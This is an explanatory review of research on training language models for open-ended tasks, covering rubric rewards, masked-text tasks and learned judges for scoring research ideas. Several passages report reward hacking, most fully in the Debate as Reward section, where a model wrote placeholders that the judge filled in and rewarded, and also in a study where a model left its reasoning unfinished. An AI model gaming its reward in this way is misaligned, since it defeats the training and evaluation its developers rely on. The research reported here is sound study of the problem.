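Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the rubric and the reference answer:

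| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone improved the score by almost 8 points, about as much as a rubric alone, and the two together improved it by 12. Much of the benefit therefore depends on someone having already answered the question, which is a problem for a capability like proposing new ideas. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

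The HealthBench results probably overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final test. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well on both. GPQA, the multiple-choice science benchmark, is a better check because it has an answer key. Rubric training also beat training with an unaided judge on GPQA, but by only 7% in relative terms, compared with as much as 31% on HealthBench.

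Gunjal and colleagues also checked whether rubrics help a judge agree with people. They made worse versions of answers that practitioners had approved, then asked judges of various sizes to score both. With a rubric, every judge more often gave the approved answer the higher score, and the smallest judges improved most. This shows that a rubric helps a judge notice planted flaws, but flaws that a model develops during training may be harder to notice, since training favours answers whose flaws the judge misses.

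The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the "pitfall" criteria, which are meant to anticipate those flaws. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

Later work has extended the method. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one project that used a verifier for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise bad mathematical reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, which an ordinary verifier would reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to agents with guidance from subject experts. Other researchers have used rubric rewards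 to train models to write research plans.

### Hiding part of a text

A developer can also change the task so that it no longer needs a judge. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) starts from text that RLVR normally can't use, such as mathematical proofs from a forum, textbook explanations and programming problems without tests. GPT-5 removes a few important steps from the text and writes several plausible but wrong replacements. The model being trained must pick the original steps from nine options, and a program checks the choice.

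For example, a chemistry textbook explains why adding ammonia to copper sulfate produces a dark blue solution. The task leaves out the equation for ammonia reacting with water, and the model has to pick it from a list that includes a wrong option where ammonia simply loses an electron. Grading the full explanation would take a chemist or a good rubric, but a program can grade the choice by comparing two letters.

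Lu and colleagues made more than 700,000 such tasks and tested them on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had stopped improving, partly because only about a quarter of its 136,000 old training tasks still produced both successes and failures. With the same extra computing time, the new tasks raised its science score by 3.48 points, while more training on the old ones raised it by 0.13. The new tasks also worked better for mathematics and programming, though the gains were smaller. Most of the tests weren't multiple-choice, so the model had learned more than how to pick options.

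They also made 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from ordinary web pages. After 100 training steps, a model with 4 billion weights improved by an average of 4.4 points on three benchmarks. Most of that gain came from one multiple-choice test, which rose by more than 10 points, while the other two benchmarks rose by 2.3 and 0.7.

After the conversion, the model has to recognise part of an explanation instead of writing one. Lu and colleagues found that with only three options, the model tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. This was less effective with nine options, and the model then both succeeded and failed over 16 attempts on more than 70% of the mathematics tasks. That figure doesn't prove that the model was reasoning, because blind guessing among nine options would produce a mixture of successes and failures about 85% of the time (1 − (8/9)^16 is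 0.85, and the chance of 16 correct guesses is negligible). The gains on other benchmarks are much stronger evidence of reasoning.

Lu and colleagues tested a version in which the model had to fill the gap in its own words and a language model compared the result with the original. The model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because it ignored the instruction and solved the whole problem from the beginning. The approach might still work with a model that follows instructions better.

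Two other losses would remain even with a perfect student. The model never has to decide what to explain or how to organise it, because the surrounding text has already settled that. The "right" option is also whatever the author wrote, which causes little trouble for a chemical equation, but a missing paragraph in an essay could have many good replacements. Golden Goose removes the work of checking answers, but it doesn't create a standard where experts lack a shared one. It also works only on text that somebody has already written.

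### Short stories

Creative writing is hard for all of these methods because competent judges can want different things. Burnham thinks the existing benchmarks for it are good attempts but not very deep or compelling, and would prefer to enter AI stories in real contests. A contest settles the disagreement by vote or by its judges' authority, but another panel might have chosen a different winner.

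A developer could train on a panel's average score, but this can favour a story that every editor finds decent over one that a single editor loves. Suppose three editors each give story A a 6, while story B gets a 10, a 4 and a 3. Story A has the higher average, 6 against about 5.7, so GRPO would favour it.

Rubrics have a similar weakness. "The ending follows from the characters' choices" is a reasonable criterion that a language model can probably check, but many dull stories meet it. A model trained on a rubric with enough such criteria will learn to write stories that meet them all, which may be the competent but unwanted prose that Sanderson had in mind. Hiding a paragraph and asking the model to reproduce it would be worse, because it would penalize the model for writing a better one.

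Researchers have tried to train models for creative writing anyway. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites *Writing-Zero*, an attempt to connect unverifiable tasks with verifiable rewards, and *RLMR*, which combines several kinds of reward for creative writing. Combining rewards can stop a model from exploiting any single one, but someone still has to decide how much each counts, and two editors might well disagree.

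## How well research ideas can be scored

Research ideas have one advantage over short stories, which is that someone can carry an idea out and see whether it works. But that can take months, and a grader who wants an earlier verdict has to score something else. An idea's score could measure at least five things:

- novelty, or how far the idea differs from earlier work
- feasibility, or whether a team could carry it out with the time and money it has
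- expert liking, or whether experienced researchers would choose it over another idea
- the result when someone tries it
- later influence, or how much other researchers build on it, which people usually measure in citations

Reviewers can give the first three scores as soon as someone writes the idea down, but the last two come much later. In the most careful test so far, the early scores predicted very little about the later ones. If they had predicted them well, a developer could train on the early scores instead of waiting for the later ones.

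### Researchers against Claude

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals written by people and by AI. Forty-nine researchers in language processing each wrote a proposal for a project on prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model. For each proposal, a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another on the same topic. The program read related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the proposals from 1 to 10.

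The reviewers rated Claude's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84. Feasibility (6.34 for Claude, 6.61 for the researchers) and the overall score (4.85 and 4.68) did not differ significantly. The researchers' ideas may not have been their best, since 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas Claude generated on a topic were distinct, so even a perfect judge would have had only those 200 to choose from.

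At the proposal stage, an idea's overall score correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and how novel (0.73) reviewers found it, but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers often disagreed with one another. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether both sorted the same ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 71.9% for finished papers at a large AI conference. The best language-model judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

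### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

For the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea from the contest. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received one of Claude's. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of about 103 hours on the project, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from wrote 181 reviews of the results.

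| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Claude's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that Claude's ideas initially seemed better than they turned out to be, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the researchers' ideas.

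The scores of individual ideas are more worrying for anyone who wants to train on scores given before the work is done. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for Claude's. The correlation for excitement about Claude's ideas was −0.32, so the proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to become the less exciting papers. The samples were small (19 and 24 projects), and the reviewers barely agreed with one another, which limits how well their scores could predict anything. But a developer who used such scores as rewards would have the same noise.

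The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes per project, nearly all to details such as datasets. For six of Claude's ideas, they replaced planned studies with human raters with automatic scoring, but excluding those six doesn't change the conclusions. A better explanation is that people reviewing a proposal tended to assume the method would work. One wrote that the idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed a large improvement. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

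Part of the drop may be regression to the mean. The 24 ideas from Claude averaged 5.65 for excitement before anyone carried them out, while all of Claude's top-ranked ideas in the contest averaged 5.18, so the follow-up seems to have included some that reviewers had overrated. That could explain up to about half a point of the 1.76-point drop. The study also covers only prompting and a model from 2024, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better.

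### Getting experts to agree

Experts' opinions of research ideas would be more useful as scores if experts agreed more, and a better scoring procedure helps them agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, two researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and some found that they had misread a proposal. After they revised their scores, the preferences they felt strongly confident about matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

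The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it leaves out most comparisons. For proposals that answer the same question, researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of 353 comparisons after the discussion, and only 19 of those also had the two-point gap. A developer who trained on ordinary pairs would mostly be training on comparisons with no agreed answer.

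The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance, though each figure could be off by about 10 points. Some errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. Models also tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to focus on that. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, accuracy rose by 17 points when the question was hidden.

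More discussion won't remove every disagreement, because researchers want different things. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposals and found that some had opposite preferences about the same pair. One researcher may value a new concept most while another prefers a method with many uses, so no single verdict can suit both.

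### Novelty according to a language model

A language model could at least score novelty quickly, since it has read far more papers than any reviewer. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested this on research questions, which are simpler to judge than full proposals. They took published computer science papers and reconstructed the questions that each had set out to answer. Models then read the earlier work behind each paper and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two experts and two language models compared the original question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and decided which was less obvious:

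| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the original | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts gave the same verdict in only 60% of cases, but both preferred the original questions overall, while both language models preferred GPT-5.5's. The originals set a high standard because a model had reconstructed them from finished papers in the most-cited tenth of each subfield. That may explain why the experts preferred them, and it makes the language models' preference for GPT-5.5's questions harder to justify.

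According to the experts, many of the generated questions looked like gaps in the literature but were only small variations on one of the earlier papers. Gemini could detect this when asked directly. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely a question stuck to a single source, it gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the originals 0.47. As with rubrics, a specific prompt produced a better verdict than a vague one, but a person had to notice the fault first.

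### Citations and later papers

Scoring a proposal by its later influence doesn't require anyone's opinion of it, because the score comes from what other researchers went on to do. *TastyBench*, an early attempt at such a test, uses 38 papers from the start of 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models. It ranks them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. A model then reads short summaries of the ideas, without results, and chooses the more promising idea in each pair. These choices produce a second ranking to compare with the first.

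Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, whether they were asked which project to pursue or which would gather citations faster. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often hint at the results, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525. The researchers conclude that these models don't have superhuman research taste, but they give no human scores, so people might do no better. They also suspect that citations are a flawed measure.

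Models are more accurate when the comparison is easier. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and year, one with many more citations than the other, and GPT-5.4 picked the more cited paper 81.6% of the time.

Citations can also help to score new ideas, provided that the ideas are new only to the model. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had Llama 3.3 write 200 ideas about AI based on research from before June 2023, then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. Each matching paper receives a score:

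h = 0.6c + 0.4v

Here c is the paper's citation count, scaled so that the most-cited paper in the collection gets 1 and the least-cited gets 0, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest h among its matches, or zero if it has none. For example, an idea whose only match is a leading-conference paper with c = 0.5 scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

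Half of the 200 ideas came from a system that first read earlier papers, and half from the same model given only the name of a topic. The ideas based on reading scored 0.297 on average and the others 0.119, but a language-model judge rated the two groups almost equally (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). The median idea based on reading scored 0.403, almost exactly what an idea would score for matching a leading-conference paper with very few citations, so a typical successful idea may have resembled an acceptable paper rather than an influential one.

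Among the ideas based on reading, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang takes this as a sign that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. Jiang may be right, as some of the high-rated failures were vague plans for "unified" frameworks. But a truly novel idea is also less likely to match a later paper, so some negative correlation would appear even if the judge were right about novelty.

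### Predicting results that are already known

Si and colleagues ended their follow-up by suggesting that developers train models to predict an idea's success from the results of earlier projects. This turns part of research taste into a checkable task:

1. The evaluator collects pairs of ideas that researchers have already tried on the same benchmarks.
2. A program or a person writes descriptions of the ideas that leave out the results.
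3. The model predicts which idea did better.
4. A program compares the prediction with the record.

The comparison in step 4 is a verifier, so a developer can use the task for RLVR. Nobody can score a newly proposed idea this way, because there is no record of how it turned out.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,585 such pairs from conference papers. Without special training, the best models did about as well as guessing. After supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a program that looked up related papers, GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, it got 29 right (64.4%), while groups of five experts voting together got 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is uncertain. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, but their result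 fits the follow-up study, where early reviews were poor predictors of how a project would turn out.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used RLVR to train a model with 8 billion weights to reason before answering. Their 11,488 pairs of ideas came from public leaderboards. The trained model reached 71.35%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training.

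A choice between two answers is an awkward task for RLVR, because a guess earns the reward half the time. When Mule and colleagues started with reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to hack the reward and left its reasoning unfinished, so they had to train it on examples of good reasoning first. Even then, it did worse than a version fine-tuned to name the winner without explanation, which reached 77.1%. Wen and colleagues saw a larger difference, with GPT-4.1 falling to about 48% when they fine-tuned it on its own reasoning. The most accurate predictors therefore give no reasons that a researcher could check.

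Such predictions can still save work. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026), a language model chose which of a research agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average benchmark score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 if the language model could run small pilot experiments first. Outside AI research, results are mixed. According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), earlier tests found that models had limited accuracy in the natural sciences and exaggerated effect sizes in social science.

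An answer key can also record opinions instead of results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, each labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. A program can check a model's answers against those labels, but a correct answer shows only that the model predicted the reviewers' scores.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) distinguishes retrospective tests, which use completed papers, from tests where nobody knows the outcome when the model chooses. In its test of the second kind, the best model matched the experts' results with less than half their computing time, though only on fixed problems with a measurable score.

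### Memory, fashion and missing records

A model's training data might already reveal which idea won. This could have happened in Jiang's test, because Llama 3.3's training data extends to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to anticipate. One of the test's best matches was with IP-Adapter, a heavily cited August 2023 paper on image generation that the training data may have covered. The problem affects both of Jiang's systems, so it weakens the claim that either can anticipate research more than it weakens the comparison between them.

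Wen and colleagues took more care to rule out memory. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ends, and the look-up program could find only papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for an earlier study, and it was right 63.6% of the time. Although this is well below 77%, it is almost the same as the 64.4% on the harder published pairs from language processing. Memory therefore seems unlikely to explain the result. The same test pairs won't rule out memory for later models, because their training data will include the papers.

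A model might also pick the winning idea from clues unrelated to its merit. Wen and colleagues took both ideas in a pair from the same paper, and because a paper's own method usually beats the older ones, a model could do well by always choosing the newer idea. But their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea also didn't make the system favor it.

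The objection that citations follow fashion is harder to answer. A modest paper on a crowded topic can collect more citations than a better one on a topic few people study. Matching papers by field and year accounts for differences between fields, but not for differences in popularity between topics within a field. A count over 15 or 30 months also misses slow successes like Riemann's geometry. A model that predicts citations well has learned something about what researchers will take up, but a developer who rewards ideas for high predicted citations will get fashionable ideas.

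Benchmark results don't have this problem, so the objection doesn't affect the tests by Wen and Mule and their colleagues. But their answer keys only record which of two methods scores higher on an existing benchmark. They can't be used to judge whether a new question is worth asking, because a new question has no leaderboard yet.

All these records also leave out ideas that nobody tried. Researchers choose what to work on and rarely publish failures, so a model trained on the record learns to compare ideas that someone already thought promising. The ideas it later has to judge will come from other models and may be much stranger. Jiang acknowledges that an idea can score zero just because nobody pursued it within 30 months, and that the method favours ideas close to what people already publish.

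*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that neglected ideas are mostly weak. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the study compares these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts reviewed a selection without knowing the source, and they rated the proposals that resembled no human paper lowest. That counts against the view that models are finding excellent ideas that people overlook. But the experts were judging proposals, and the largest gap between the models' proposals and the human papers was in expected success, which reviewers had misjudged in the follow-up study.

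The only complete solution is to carry out ideas that nobody would have picked and record both the failures and the successes. The follow-up study did this on a small scale by assigning ideas at random, and its 43 projects took about 4,400 hours.

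## Training models to propose ideas with a learned judge

A developer who can't run thousands of hours of experiments can reward ideas based on their predicted results. A second model, the judge, makes these predictions, much like the reward model in RLHF. The outcome depends on what the judge learned from, and researchers have tried citations, one person's ratings, published solutions and rubrics.

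### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues used citations to train a judge, then used the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Training the judge was ordinary RLVR. They took 2.1 million preprints published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but one with 100 and 80 would not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

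The judge is given the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the citation record and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares eight attempts at each pair.

The test used 1,000 other pairs with wider gaps. Tong and colleagues showed the judge each pair twice, reversing the order of the papers the second time, and counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero.

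| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% | not trained |

The larger judge's lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers (87.5% against 83.5%). Still, the judge is a fairly small open model, and it performed about as well overall as a leading commercial one.

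The skill carried over to papers from 2025, where the larger judge improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. Biology was harder. On 160 pairs of preprints, the larger judge improved from 65.0% to 70.6% and the smaller one only from 53.1% to 56.3%.

Papers on popular topics tend to be cited more, so a judge might succeed just by recognising those topics. To test this, Tong and colleagues built 245 pairs whose texts were unusually similar in subject. Training still improved accuracy by at least 8 points on these pairs, so topic popularity can't fully explain the judge's success. The judge does use popularity, though. In one published example, it correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms would stay relevant for longer.

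### A tournament among the model's own ideas

In the second stage, a model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up idea. For example, given a paper on whether RLVR can teach a model to do things it couldn't already do, the trained model suggested giving extra reward to promising attempts that differ from those the original model usually makes.

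The judge now supplies the reward. The model writes eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. An idea's reward is its win rate:

r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j), summed over every other idea j

G is the number of ideas, and s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j and 0 if it prefers j. Suppose there are only four ideas and the judge makes six comparisons. A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D:

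| Idea | Wins | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The judge only compares two ideas and picks the better one, which Tong and colleagues consider easier and more reliable than rating how good a single idea is.

Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. With an even number of ideas, the wins can't divide equally, so every group changes the model, whereas the model learns nothing from a group of pass/fail attempts if all of them fail. Using every group saves computing, but it also means that the model learns from groups of equally good ideas, where the judge's choices are mostly noise.

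### How much the citation data added

Tong and colleagues used the 4-billion-weight judge to train two idea generators. They gave the same 200 papers to the larger generator and to the model it started from, and compared their ideas. The trained model won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% on another 200 papers from later in the year. Training raised its average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 30.3% to 54.2%.

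Much of this improvement didn't depend on citations. When the team repeated the training with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model as the judge, with no citation training, the generator still beat its starting model 73.0% of the time. That is 23 points above an even match (50%), compared with 31.5 points when the judge was trained on citations. The citation data therefore added 8.5 points, or 12.5 on the later papers.

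The final verdicts also came from language models. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on each pair of ideas, using the same prompt as the judge in training, which asks which of two papers has more citations. The 81.5% therefore shows that ideas from a model trained to score well with one citation predictor also scored well with three others. Tong and colleagues defend the panel on the grounds that it picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of their test pairs. But those abstracts described finished work, often including its results, which a new idea doesn't have yet. In the follow-up study by Si and colleagues, Claude's proposals lost their early lead once researchers had carried them out. Nobody carried out any of the ideas in this project, which the paper lists as a limitation.

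Other researchers already use the judge to evaluate models. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports how often the larger judge predicts that a model's proposal will gather more citations than a reconstructed grant proposal. If the judge makes systematic errors, a model that exploits them will get inflated scores on such tests too.

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) criticises the training pairs because the two papers in a pair usually pursue different goals, so a judge can base its choice on how popular a topic is or how an abstract phrases its results. The paper's judge reads a research goal and an idea for reaching it, without the results, and predicts one of five levels of citations per year. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing.

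They used this judge to train an idea generator, and kept the judge's papers separate from the generator's so that the generator couldn't benefit from papers the judge had memorised. All the ideas in a training group address the same goal, so the goal's popularity doesn't affect which idea wins. In a comparison with published ideas for the same goals, the share of the generator's ideas rated as impactful rose from 30.66% to 51.66%. However, the reward is still a citation forecast, and the ideas were not tested.

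### Learning one researcher's taste

Fan and colleagues found that researchers can want opposite things from an idea. An average over a whole field hides this, so in *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge for each researcher. They collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models answer each one, producing 2,000 ideas. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it. Three language models also rated the ideas on criteria such as novelty and feasibility.

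Each set of ratings trained its own reward model. Gu and colleagues then checked how well each reward model could order pairs of ideas from 80 requests that it hadn't trained on:

| Source of the training ratings | Accuracy for PhD researcher 1 | Accuracy for PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
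| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the reward model trained on Haiku's ratings was nearly useless for predicting what the two people liked. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any project that uses language models for both the reward and the final evaluation.

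The table is weaker evidence that the reward models learned personal taste. A model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's ratings almost as well as a model trained on the other's own ratings. The gap was 2 points for the first researcher and 5 for the second. The models may have mostly learned taste that the two researchers share.

Rating 2,000 ideas is also a lot of work for anyone. Fan and colleagues needed only 15 comparisons from each of the seven researchers in their study. Their system first scores every proposal on six criteria, such as generality and depth, and learns how a field as a whole weighs them. It then uses each researcher's 15 comparisons to adjust those weights for that person. But the system only ranks existing proposals, and doesn't train a model to write new ones.

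Gu and colleagues did, using GRPO on a model with 8 billion weights. The reward for an idea is:

R = s_taste − (p_faith + p_nov + p_feas + p_sig + p_coh) − p_format − p_length

Here s_taste is the reward model's score. A general-purpose language model sets the five penalties in brackets, worth up to 1 point each, for ideas that misrepresent earlier work, repeat it, or are impractical, unimportant or incoherent. The last two penalties, for bad formatting and excessive length, can reach 2 points each. The PhD researchers' ratings span 4 points and the five quality penalties together span 5, so the general-purpose model may have influenced the ideas as much as the researchers did.

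An experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra in the researcher's role supports the same conclusion. Terra chose the full system's ideas over those of a version without the quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, but over those of a version without the taste score in only 51. General quality checks seem to have improved the ideas more than the model of the researcher's taste did.

### What 19 out of 30 is worth

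For the final test, each PhD researcher compared ideas from their own trained model with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. The first preferred the trained model in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that the first researcher had no real preference and chose by tossing a coin. The chance of 19 or more wins would be:

P(X ≥ 19) = [C(30, 19) + C(30, 20) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2^30 = 107,636,402 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.10

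C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 30. If each choice were a coin flip, the chance of 19 or more wins would be about 10%. The chance of 17 or more would be about 29%, and the chance of at least 36 wins out of the combined 60 would be about 8%. A 95% confidence interval for the first researcher's true preference runs from roughly 45% to 78%, so the model could be slightly worse than GPT-4.1 or far better.

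GPT-4.1 is also an old model to compare against, released in April 2025. The comparison can't show what caused a win, because the PhD researchers didn't compare their model's ideas with those of the same model before training, or with those of the model trained for the other researcher. The language models did compare ideas from models trained for different judges, and each preferred those of its own model to those of the other two. But their ratings had just proved a poor guide to what the people the system is meant to serve prefer.

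### Rewarding a match with a published idea

A developer can have the judge compare ideas with published ones instead of relying on its taste. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) took accepted conference papers and extracted the question each one answered, without revealing the answer. The model being trained proposes an answer, and the judge decides whether its core method matches the paper's. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rationale is that language models are better at detecting similarity than novelty.

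The model still learned to exploit the judge. Some of its ideas were very long, and others were too vague to be wrong. In the strangest cases, it wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge was given both the question and the real paper's abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself, decided that this matched the abstract, and gave a score of 1.

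After trying more than 50 prompts, Salimi and colleagues divided the judge's work among three copies of a language model. Two act as analysts, who break the paper's idea and the proposed idea into parts and argue about whether they match. The third, an evaluator, reads the argument and decides. The researchers tested this on 177 cases labelled by seven experts, including examples of cheating from earlier training runs. All the ideas the three-part judge rewarded did match, compared with 85% for a single judge, but it rewarded only 30% of the matching ideas, down from 49%.

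The judge's rewards were all correct, but there were only about 17 of them. An accuracy of 78% on 177 cases means about 39 errors, and every one was a match that the judge missed. If those 39 are 70% of the true matches, there were about 56 matches, which leaves about 17 that the judge rewarded. A judge that was wrong about one reward in six would still get 17 right in a row about 5% of the time. The team also chose the design using these same cases, so the judge probably does worse on new ones.

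Salimi and colleagues argue that missing a good idea does less harm than rewarding a bad one. That is reasonable, because a model can learn to repeat whatever earned a false reward. Missing a good idea still does some harm, because GRPO makes that idea less likely if another idea in its group earns a reward.

People then scored ideas for 30 open questions from PhD candidates. On a five-point scale, the trained model beat its starting model on novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and expected effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but scored slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). However, the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it picked as most novel, which may explain part of its lead.

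The larger problem is that a solution better than the published one gets no reward unless it uses the same method. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour proposals that resemble well-known work over original ones.

### Rubrics for research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, trained a model to plan how to reach research goals that people had chosen. A language model extracted a goal from each of a set of published papers, along with a rubric of ten things that a good plan must include. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. The rubric's requirements included a fully automatic method that could stop revising the instructions once they no longer changed much.

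Qwen3-30B wrote the plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. Only the grader was given the rubric, which made grading easier than planning. A rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of items satisfied, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

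This project has the best human evidence of the group. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70% of about 300 verdicts, with a margin of error of around 5 percentage points. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of ten.

The experts agreed much less about individual goals. All three preferred the same model's plan for only 33 goals, and they chose the trained model's plan for 31 of those. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, regardless of the goal, we would expect about 37 unanimous results. The overall improvement is clear, but one expert's judgment of one plan would be a noisy reward.

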